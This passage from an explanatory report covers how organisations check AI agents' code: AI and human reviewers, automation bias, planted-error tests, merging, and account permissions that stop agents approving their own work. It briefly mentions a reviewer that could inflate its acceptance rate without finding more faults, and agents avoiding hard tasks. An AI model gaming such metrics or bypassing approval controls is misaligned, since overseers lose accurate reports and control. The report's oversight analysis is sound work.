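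| OpenAI | Authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments | Whether the changes were improvements |

Neither company reports how many faults its reviewer missed, so none of these figures measures recall. Anthropic also reports that its reviewer had findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines.

OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model, so OpenAI's figures also help show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and on 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known faults, it found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when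 it had less computing time. Codex's faults may simply have been harder to find. The test included only faults that people had already identified, so it can't reveal faults that both the model and human reviewers miss.

Developers outside the two companies report more problems with AI comments. Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked about these comments, 54% said they missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often. Comments that lead to changes are also not always correct. One interviewee described comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, and said authors introduced new problems by following them.

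The form of a comment affects whether anyone acts on it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments on GitHub, in which those with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to changes. An AI reviewer could therefore raise its acceptance rate by including more code suggestions, without finding more faults.

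In Song's experiments, only 21% to 35% of the findings in an average review matched a planted error. The true share of correct findings was probably higher, because the scoring counted correct findings about other faults as false alarms.

### Whether a second model is independent enough

There is strong evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes, which supports critics of AI review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

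When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. In the shop, a reviewing model similar to the first might accept a £5 refund for the £15 shirt because it also took "what they paid" to mean the card payment.

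Adding more models helps surprisingly little when they vote on a single answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

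*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so agreement among AI reviewers is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

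A panel worth only a few independent votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, so adding a new family improved the panel more than adding a new prompt.

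Code review also differs from voting because one correct warning is enough if the developer acts on it, whereas a model that spots a problem can be outvoted by eight that don't. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 missed many of the same errors as Claude but still found 29 that Claude did not.

Whether a second model is worth paying for depends on what the organisation's other checks catch. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes a year, and 30 faulty ones get past both its tests and its developer. A second model that costs £1 a change catches 5 of the 30 and raises 100 false alarms, each of which takes £5 of time to dismiss. The total cost is £1,500, or £300 for each error stopped. At $20 a change, close to what Anthropic charges, the same five errors would cost $4,000 each before counting the false alarms. The shop could run the cheap reviewer on everything and keep the expensive one for changes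 like the refund rule. The benefit of the second check disappears if the developer reads less carefully because a model has already looked.

An organisation can roughly estimate a review bot's precision and recall from its existing pull request records. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, describes one method. A model lists the suggestions that people and the bot made on each pull request and marks which ones the final code reflects. This method misses any fault that neither the bot nor a person noticed.

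A trial with known faults avoids that gap. The shop could collect past changes that later caused trouble, mix them with sound ones, and have each arrangement review them all as they stood before anyone found the faults. Some of the work should be new output from the shop's own agent, so that any leniency towards it shows up. The developer would then count the faults each arrangement caught that the existing checks had missed, and record its false alarms and cost.

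The trial should include faults in the request as well as in the code. A reviewer that can search the shop's software might find the code for the three-for-two offer and flag that the request doesn't say what happens when a customer returns two of the shirts.

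## Checking by people

An employee who knows the shop may notice that the refund rule gives away a shirt, even after the tests and every AI reviewer have missed it. But people read slowly, get tired and tend to trust work that looks finished. An organisation that relies on people to check work needs to know how much they can check properly and what share of the errors they catch.

### Working out review capacity

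Suppose a company has ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a week on reviews, and an average change takes half an hour to check. Together they can check 120 changes a week. If 200 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks. Clearing it would take the reviewers almost seven weeks, even if nothing new arrived.

Rework reduces this capacity. If a third of the changes come back for a second 15-minute check, the average rises to 35 minutes a change, and the same ten people can check only about 103 a week.

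Leaving rework aside, the company could close the gap in several ways:

| Choice | What it would take | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Seven more people with the same hours | They may not know the business well enough to find the serious errors |
| Fewer changes | A limit of 120 a week on what the agents submit | Useful work waits |
| Smaller changes | Less content in each, so that an average review takes 18 minutes | Splitting a change in two without removing anything leaves just as much to read |
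| Sampling | Full reviews of 120 changes and none of the other 80 | Only the tests and AI reviewers can catch errors in the 80 |
| Less depth | 18 minutes on each of the 200 | Reviewers catch fewer of the errors in each change |

Reviewing a random sample of 120 out of 200 changes covers 60% of the work. If a half-hour review catches 70% of the errors in a change, the sample catches on average 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, of all errors. The same reviewing time would allow 18 minutes for every change, which is better only if the shorter review catches more than 42% of errors. Even then, a hurried reviewer may catch the obvious errors and miss the serious ones.

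Choosing changes by risk is usually better. If 50 of the 200 changes could do serious harm, as the refund rule could, reviewing those in full takes 25 hours. The other 35 hours cover 70 of the remaining 150. If the company picks those 70 at random, the errors found in them also show roughly how many to expect in the 80 that nobody reads.

If managers don't choose, reviewers are likely to cut the depth themselves. Tate and Yang describe this happening outside software in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. They estimate that the person who drafted a report or proposal used to do about 80% of the work, and the reviewer did the rest. Now the drafter can produce 50 plausible pages in half an hour, and the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers "let it go" because they can't keep up. Others burn out and leave, and their junior replacements may trust the AI system's output more readily. The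 article is an opinion piece that draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, so its percentages are impressions.

### What one company did when its volume tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how one company dealt with this shortage. The unnamed company sells software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each merged, and gave them a year to do it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

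The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (a human review with at least one written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
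| Only silent approval (a human approval without a comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with human review fell, and almost all of the decline was in substantive review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 had a substantive review. By the end there were 310, of which about 65 had one. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Because careful review per person stayed about the same while the number of pull requests grew, the number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to about 245.

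Substantive review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed pull requests took at least 63 hours from the first recorded edit to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests recovered, but only because more of them skipped substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

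More faults may have got through. One sign of this would be more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but this is weak evidence about quality.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests. Reverts also leave out faults that nobody notices or that developers repair, which is often easier than undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

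The researchers also looked at what authors did in the week after merging a pull request. After merging an AI-authored one, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other work. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. This is a rough test because the researchers could not see which files each fix changed.

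Some faults would not show up in any of these figures. For example, if the refund rule gives away a shirt with some returns, nobody reverts it until the finance manager notices the loss, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. He et al. conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out slower damage. They studied an unusually favourable case, a company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its engineers' spending on it.

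### Review on public projects

Duma and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers.

This does not mean that projects neglect AI-generated work in particular. The researchers also compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects:

| | AI-generated | Human-written |
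|---|---|---|
| Had any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by people alone (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed by AI alone (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34% | 22% |
| Had any recorded human review | 30% | 31% |

In these projects, AI-generated changes were slightly more likely than other changes to get a review. People took part in reviewing both kinds about equally often, but those reviewing AI-generated changes more often worked alongside an AI reviewer. The 61% may therefore have more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat agents' work.

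The results of both this study and the company study depend on what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and approved it. By that measure, about half the pull requests in the company that He and colleagues studied would no longer count as reviewed by a human. A comment doesn't prove that anyone assessed the work either. A company that counts every comment as a substantive review would include instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix the formatting. These made up 26% of human comments on AI-generated changes, compared with 2% on human-written ones.

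*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports from its analysis of GitHub that in 40% of AI-generated pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 22%. Whether AI-generated work gets more or less independent review than human-written work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. When roles are separated, the developer should not count as one, because the developer and the agent together hold the generation role.

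The same analysis found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. Public projects may have become more careful while the company became less so. The two studies used different data and definitions, so neither trend shows what is happening in general.

### Automation bias

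Even a reviewer with plenty of time may put too much trust in a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a developer commits an error of commission by accepting an incorrect £5 refund because an AI reviewer called it correct, and an error of omission by never looking at old orders because the AI reviewer flagged no problem with them.

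Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check AI output. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

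Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the number itself was wrong, for instance because two digits had been confused. They caught about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on what counts as valid, although those rules were shown at the bottom of every screen. An error in how the refund rule handles the three-for-two offer is of this last kind, because all the numbers look normal until someone applies the shop's policy.

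The effort required and people's attitudes to AI also affected how many errors they missed. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A small bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

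The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people's first experiences of a system strongly shaped their later use of it. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong checked the rest about as well as those whose first three were all correct. Every participant saw an AI answer, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made without one.

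Medical experiments provide better evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

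Some of that gap may be because the other doctors had correct help on all six cases. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below baseline, so wrong advice may be worse than no advice for some people.

Experience offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded this share of the mammograms correctly:

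| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did equally well when the advice was correct, so an organisation that monitored its reviewers only when the AI system was right would see no difference between them. The researchers supplied the suggestions, and nearly a third of those in the main part of the experiment were wrong, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

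*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews to help them. The AI reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code, and they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident. A reviewer who starts from a list of AI comments may spend their time on those and leave the rest of the change unread.

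### Fatigue and habit

Reviewers may also check less carefully over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-generated pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half. Their written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

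There are at least three possible explanations for the rise in approvals. The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Reviewers may have been overloaded, since the median wait for a pull request review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or approving may have become a habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved. Nobody measured how many faults the reviewers missed.

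A second analysis of the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), is less discouraging. Although reviewers commented less often, the comments they still wrote were about as long, varied and specific as their earlier ones. A team that looked for vague comments as a sign of tired reviewers would therefore probably have missed the change.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, giving a second review to work at the end of a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside the faults that surfaced later. They did not test these measures. Rotation also has a drawback in a small organisation, because the shop's next reviewer might never have run a promotion.

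Reviewers can also tire within a single day. Yu, Liu and Zhang cite the psychologist Mackworth's finding that people get worse at detecting things when they keep watch for a long time. A reviewer with six hours a week will probably do better with several short sessions than with one long one, though none of these studies tested how long a session should be.

### What to ask reviewers, and how to show them the work

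A reviewer who only has to answer "Does this look all right?" can say yes without looking closely. A good question has an answer that the reviewer must work out, and it concerns something that tests and AI reviewers are likely to miss. For the refund rule, the shop could divide the questions like this:

| Reviewer | Question | What they see first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | How much do we owe the customer on each of these eight returns? | The orders and payments, without the new code's answers |
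| Developer | Which past orders could this code misread? | The acceptance criteria and the changed lines, without the AI reviewer's comments |
| Staff who handle returns | Which of last week's parcels would this rule get wrong? | The parcels and the test copy of the shop |

*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI, so the finance manager works out the refunds before seeing the code's answers. This takes longer, so the shop might do it for eight well-chosen returns and have the software compare the rest. The eight should include at least one three-for-two order. The developer can read the AI reviewer's comments afterwards and check anything new in them.

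A written explanation of why the work is correct may not help. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. So a paragraph on how the agent handled vouchers is less useful to the finance manager than a row showing the price, card payment, voucher and refund side by side. In a report, the equivalent is a link from each figure to the page it came from.

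Reviewers may also benefit from a signal about where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

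The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light also used assessments from three more models. If those models all miss the same error, the light would be green for a wrong answer and could make a reviewer less careful. The shop could use such a signal to decide which changes get extra time, but the refund rule should get a full review whatever colour the light shows.

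Rejecting work should take no more effort than approving it. In the emissions experiment, people let more errors through when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A reviewer should be able to write "this looks wrong for gift returns" and send the change back without working out the fix. This will produce more false alarms, which the requester can usually clear up faster than the reviewer could.

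### Measuring a check by planting errors

Most organisations know how many problems their reviewers found, but not how many the reviewers missed. One way to find out is to plant errors. Someone who will not take part in the review puts 20 errors into copies of real changes and keeps a list of them. The reviewers check the copies in the normal way, and whoever planted the errors counts how many were caught. If the reviewers catch 14, their catch rate is 70% and their miss rate is 30%.

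Small tests give only a rough estimate of a checker's catch rate. For a checker who catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. A team that can't plant 100 errors at once can plant a few every month and add up the results.

The method also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers catch 14 of the 20 planted errors and also find 21 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 21 are about 70% of the total, so there are about 30 real errors and about 9 are still in the work.

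That assumption is weak because the result depends heavily on which errors the organiser plants. Participants in the emissions experiment would have caught, on average, about 77% of the errors in a test with 18 wrong numbers and 2 broken rules, but only about 36% in a test with 2 wrong numbers and 18 broken rules. AI reviewers vary even more. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they detected between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One bug was an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days.

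The best errors to plant are therefore the organisation's own past faults, mixed with sound changes, as in the trial of AI reviewers. The shop should report a separate catch rate for each kind of fault, such as rounding, vouchers and special offers.

Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors from time to time, because they may otherwise feel tricked. They should not know when, because they may then be extra careful only on test days. The organiser must remove every planted error before the merge, and working on copies that nobody can release is safest. Planting errors can also serve as training. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which the AI system's code contained small, realistic bugs and students received feedback, so that they would get used to testing and repairing such code.

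### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An organisation can also make an estimate without planting anything, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. Since the second reviewer found 15, there are probably about 30 in total. In general,

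estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unfound.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of errors that both reviewers found. If they had found only 8 in common, the formula would give a total of about 38 errors, with 10 or 11 unfound. If they had found 12 in common, it would give 25, with only 2 unfound. Somebody has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error, and a few such decisions can change the estimate considerably.

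A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose the work contains 40 errors, but 10 of them concern the three-for-two offer, which neither reviewer knows about. The reviewers can find only the other 30. Their counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, so the formula would still give a total of 30, implying that 5 errors remain when there are actually 15.

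The same thing happens if some errors are merely harder for both reviewers to see. Both tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap. Because the overlap is the number the formula divides by, a larger overlap makes the estimated total smaller. The earlier formula for correlated misses shows how much correlation it would take to hide more errors behind the same three counts:

| True number of errors | Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Errors that neither found |
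|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 25 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 35 |

The company can't tell from the counts which row it is in. Correlations of this size are realistic, since the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses in Song's experiment was about 0.31. Putting the counts from that experiment into the new formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, instead of the true 150. By that estimate, 17 errors would have remained, when there were actually 65.

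Reviewers who read the same AI output first are especially likely to share blind spots. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestions can make their work look better than it is. For this estimate, both reviewers should therefore work from the same instructions, without seeing the AI reviewer's comments or talking to each other. If one looks only for security problems and the other only for wrong refunds, they will find almost none of the same problems, and the formula will give far too high a total.

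Even with these precautions, the company should treat the estimate of 5 remaining errors as a minimum. It can test whether the reviewers share blind spots by planting a few errors that only someone with particular knowledge would catch, such as a wrong refund on a three-for-two order. If both reviewers miss all of them, the company needs a third reviewer who knows about the offer.

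## Integrating checked work and releasing it

The tests and reviewers have checked the refund rule against the shop's software as it was when the coding agent started work. Other people and agents have been changing that software since. Somebody now has to combine the refund rule with those changes, test the result, and release it without exposing every customer to a fault at once.

### How two sound changes can fail together

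Suppose the finance manager finds that the shop records slightly too much sales tax. Its prices include tax at 20%, so the £9.99 price of a T-shirt is made up of £8.325 for the shop and £1.665 in tax. The software rounds the tax on each item to £1.67 and records the other £8.32 as the shop's share. On an order for three T-shirts it records £5.01 in tax, but the exact amount is £4.995, which rounds to £5.00. A second agent changes the software to keep exact amounts for each item and round the tax once, on the whole order.

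The new refund code reads the same records. The sales accounts need the shop's share and the tax separately, so the code looks up both amounts for the returned item, rounds each to the nearest penny and adds them.

| Version of the software | Shop's share | Tax | Refund on a £9.99 T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New refund rule, old tax code | £8.32 | £1.67 | £9.99 |
| Old refund rule, new tax code | Not used | Not used | £9.99 (the list price) |
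| Both changes | £8.325, rounded to £8.33 | £1.665, rounded to £1.67 | £10.00 |

Each change passes its tests on its own, but together the changes refund a penny more than the customer paid, which breaks one of the acceptance criteria. If the payment system rejects any refund that exceeds the payment, even by a penny, the customer gets nothing back.

A reviewer of either change could easily miss this fault, because half of it is in the other change. Git, which most teams use to store and combine code, would also fail to detect it. Git reports a conflict when two changes alter the same or neighbouring lines, and these two alter different files.

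The number of possible clashes grows faster than the amount of work. When *n* changes are open at once, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could clash, so 20 open changes make 190 pairs and 60 make 1,770. If one pair in 200 clashes, a team that triples its open changes from 20 to 60 can expect about nine clashes instead of about one.

### The integrator's steps

| Step | What the integrator does | Test that belongs to it |
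|---|---|---|
| Order the changes | Decides which goes first and which must wait | Dependency test: does each change work with only the changes ahead of it? |
| Test the combination | Builds a trial version containing all of them | Integration test: does a whole transaction, from purchase to refund, come out right? |
| Resolve conflicts | Has somebody correct the changes that clash | Regression test: do both changes still meet their own criteria? |
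| Release to a small share of users | Switches a few customers to the new version | Smoke test: do the basic functions work on the live system? |
| Watch | Compares those customers with the rest | Comparison test: do the two groups' figures differ only as intended? |
| Widen or reverse | Switches more customers over, or goes back | Rollback test, run before the release: does the old version still work on the new records? |

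The tax change should go first here because the refund code depends on the tax records. The first agent can then adapt the refund code without having to redo the work when the records change. Releasing the two changes on different days also helps, because if total refunds jump after one release, the shop knows which change to investigate.

To fix the clash, the refund code should add the exact amounts and round once, so that £8.325 and £1.665 make £9.99. This is a simple fix, but whoever writes it is producing new code, even if they think of it as tidying up a merge. The developer should send it back to the agent or ask a colleague to check it, because otherwise nobody else will have read the last edit before release.

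A small first release limits the damage from faults that testing didn't catch. If the new rule overpays by £5 on each of 400 discounted items a week, releasing it to 5% of customers costs £100 a week instead of £2,000. The shop should assign whole orders to one version or the other, because a customer who returns three shirts from one order on different days could otherwise get refunds under two rules.

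The drawback is that a small release reveals rare faults slowly. If a fault affects a share *p* of returned items, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* items is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the fault affects one discounted return in 50. With 5% of customers on the new rule, the shop handles 20 of these returns a week under it, which gives a 33% chance of meeting the fault in the first week. It takes about 150 returns to reach a 95% chance, which is more than seven weeks at 5% of customers but a week and a half at 25%. During the trial, the shop goes on overpaying everyone still on the old rule. It might therefore spend a week at 5% to catch gross errors, move to 25% for two weeks, and then switch everybody to the new rule.

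Users can also encounter a fault without anyone noticing it. No customer will complain about being refunded an extra penny, so the software should compare every refund with the original payment and alert the developer if the refund is larger.

Going back to the old version can also fail. If the shop reverses the tax change after a week, the old accounts code may be unable to read amounts such as £8.325. The developer can check for this beforehand by running the old version on a copy of the new records.

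### A person, an agent or a queue

An automatic merge queue holds approved changes in line. It tests the first change in a trial version made from the shared code plus that change, and the second in a trial version that includes both. If a change's trial version passes, the queue merges the change. Otherwise, it removes the change and rebuilds the trial versions behind it. With the tax change first in line, the refund rule's trial version would contain both changes, and a test of buying and returning a £9.99 T-shirt would fail, so the queue would not merge the refund rule.

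Slow tests limit how many changes a queue can merge. If the tests take 20 minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge 24 changes in an eight-hour day. Testing them in batches of five raises the limit to 120, but one bad change then fails the whole batch, and the queue must split the batch to find the cause. If 5% of changes fail, a batch of five passes about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a batch of ten only 60%.

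| Integrator | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Can see that two changes conflict in purpose | Handles few changes a day |
| Dedicated agent | Can rewrite code so that both changes work, at any hour | May settle a conflict by dropping something that one change needed |
| Automatic queue | Applies the same tests to every change and never skips one | Lets through any clash that no test covers |

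Suppose the marketing team replaces the three-for-two offer with half-price second items the same week the refund rule goes out. The code may merge without conflicts, but customers who bought under the old offer will be returning shirts for another month. Someone who knows the shop would ask which offer applies to them. The shop's developer could therefore let a queue handle every merge, but personally decide the order and release of any change that involves money.

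### Cursor's attempt to use an integrator

The best-known evidence against a separate integrator comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's update failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

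Dividing the roles worked better. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also built an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it "created more bottlenecks than it solved". Workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. In close to a week, the agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. Hundreds of workers added to the same copy of the code with few conflicts.

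The pace explains much of this. The Decoder reports that an earlier group of Cursor's agents, which included an integrator, made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of edits) an hour. An integrator that spent one minute on each would have needed almost 17 hours to handle one hour's commits.

Lin gives no figures for how often the combined code broke, with or without the integrator. "Minimal conflicts" probably refers to conflicts that Git can detect, and Git would not detect the clash between the refund rule and the tax change. An experimental browser is also a low-risk test, since no customer loses money when it fails. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that they work well together.

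Cursor also kept some of the integrator's work when it removed the role. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The combined changes passed the automated tests, but Lin says they still needed careful review.

Cursor's experience is a good reason not to send every small edit through one agent, but there is still good reason to test the combined version and to name a person who decides when it is ready. An organisation whose agents make thousands of edits a day can let them resolve their own conflicts on a working copy, and have the integrator check that copy before it is released to customers.

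### Enforcing the split with accounts and permissions

A policy that agents may not merge their own work achieves little if their logins still allow them to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to separate, and to define access to its systems in a way that supports this separation.

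In its discussion of the control, NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Otherwise an administrator could grant themselves a permission, use it and delete the record. Another control in the catalogue, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, covers who may make changes. An optional addition to it requires two people to authorise changes to components the organisation selects, and the refund code would be a sensible one to include.

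For the shop, the permissions might look like this:

| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Propose changes on its own copy of the code | Approve, merge or release anything, or edit the acceptance tests |
| Operations manager | Instruct the agent and comment on its work | Approve or merge changes they asked for |
| Developer | Approve and merge other people's changes | Merge their own changes without a colleague's approval |
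| Finance manager | Approve the release of changes to refunds | Edit the code |
| Release software | Release an approved version and reverse it | Alter that version |
| Administrator | Set these permissions | Edit or delete the log of who used them |

The agent needs its own account. If it works through the operations manager's login, the software cannot distinguish its actions from the manager's, and the provenance record will list the manager as the author of code they have never read. If it can also use the developer's login, it can approve its own work under the developer's name.

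GitHub applies several of these rules to its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent can add code only to a single branch (a separate working copy), and it cannot approve or merge a pull request. GitHub records Copilot as the author of the agent's commits and the person who requested the work as co-author, with a link to the log of what the agent did. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a project requires approvals, the requester's own does not count and somebody else must approve. If an agent runs on a schedule, the same restriction applies to whoever set it up. These restrictions follow the principle that a person and the agent they instruct count as one producer.

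The rule works only if the project requires approvals, and GitHub lets owners and administrators merge without one. Administrators can also exempt the agent from chosen rules that people still have to follow, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025). GitHub introduced the exemption because the agent could not comply with every rule. For example, it could not sign its commits at the time.

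Since September 2026, Copilot's reviewer can also give an approval that counts towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this as a trial feature that is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub had extended the reviewer's automatic reviews to pull requests by Copilot's own agent, but it does not say whether the reviewer's approvals can count on those. If they can, the operations manager could start the agent, get Copilot's approval and merge the result without involving a second person. Administrators can limit which files Copilot may approve, so the shop could allow its approval for product descriptions but not for refunds.

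Code can also do harm before anyone merges it, because the build runs it. The build may hold passwords and access keys, so GitHub by default waits for a person to click a button before running automated jobs on the agent's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes this wait. The agent then gets its test results sooner, but the build runs code that nobody has read. A team that wants faster results can first remove the passwords and keys from the build.

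These rules protect only one route into the live system. NIST warns in its discussion that violations of separation can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider all its systems together. An agent that cannot merge code on GitHub can still change every refund in the shop if it holds a login for the live database.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

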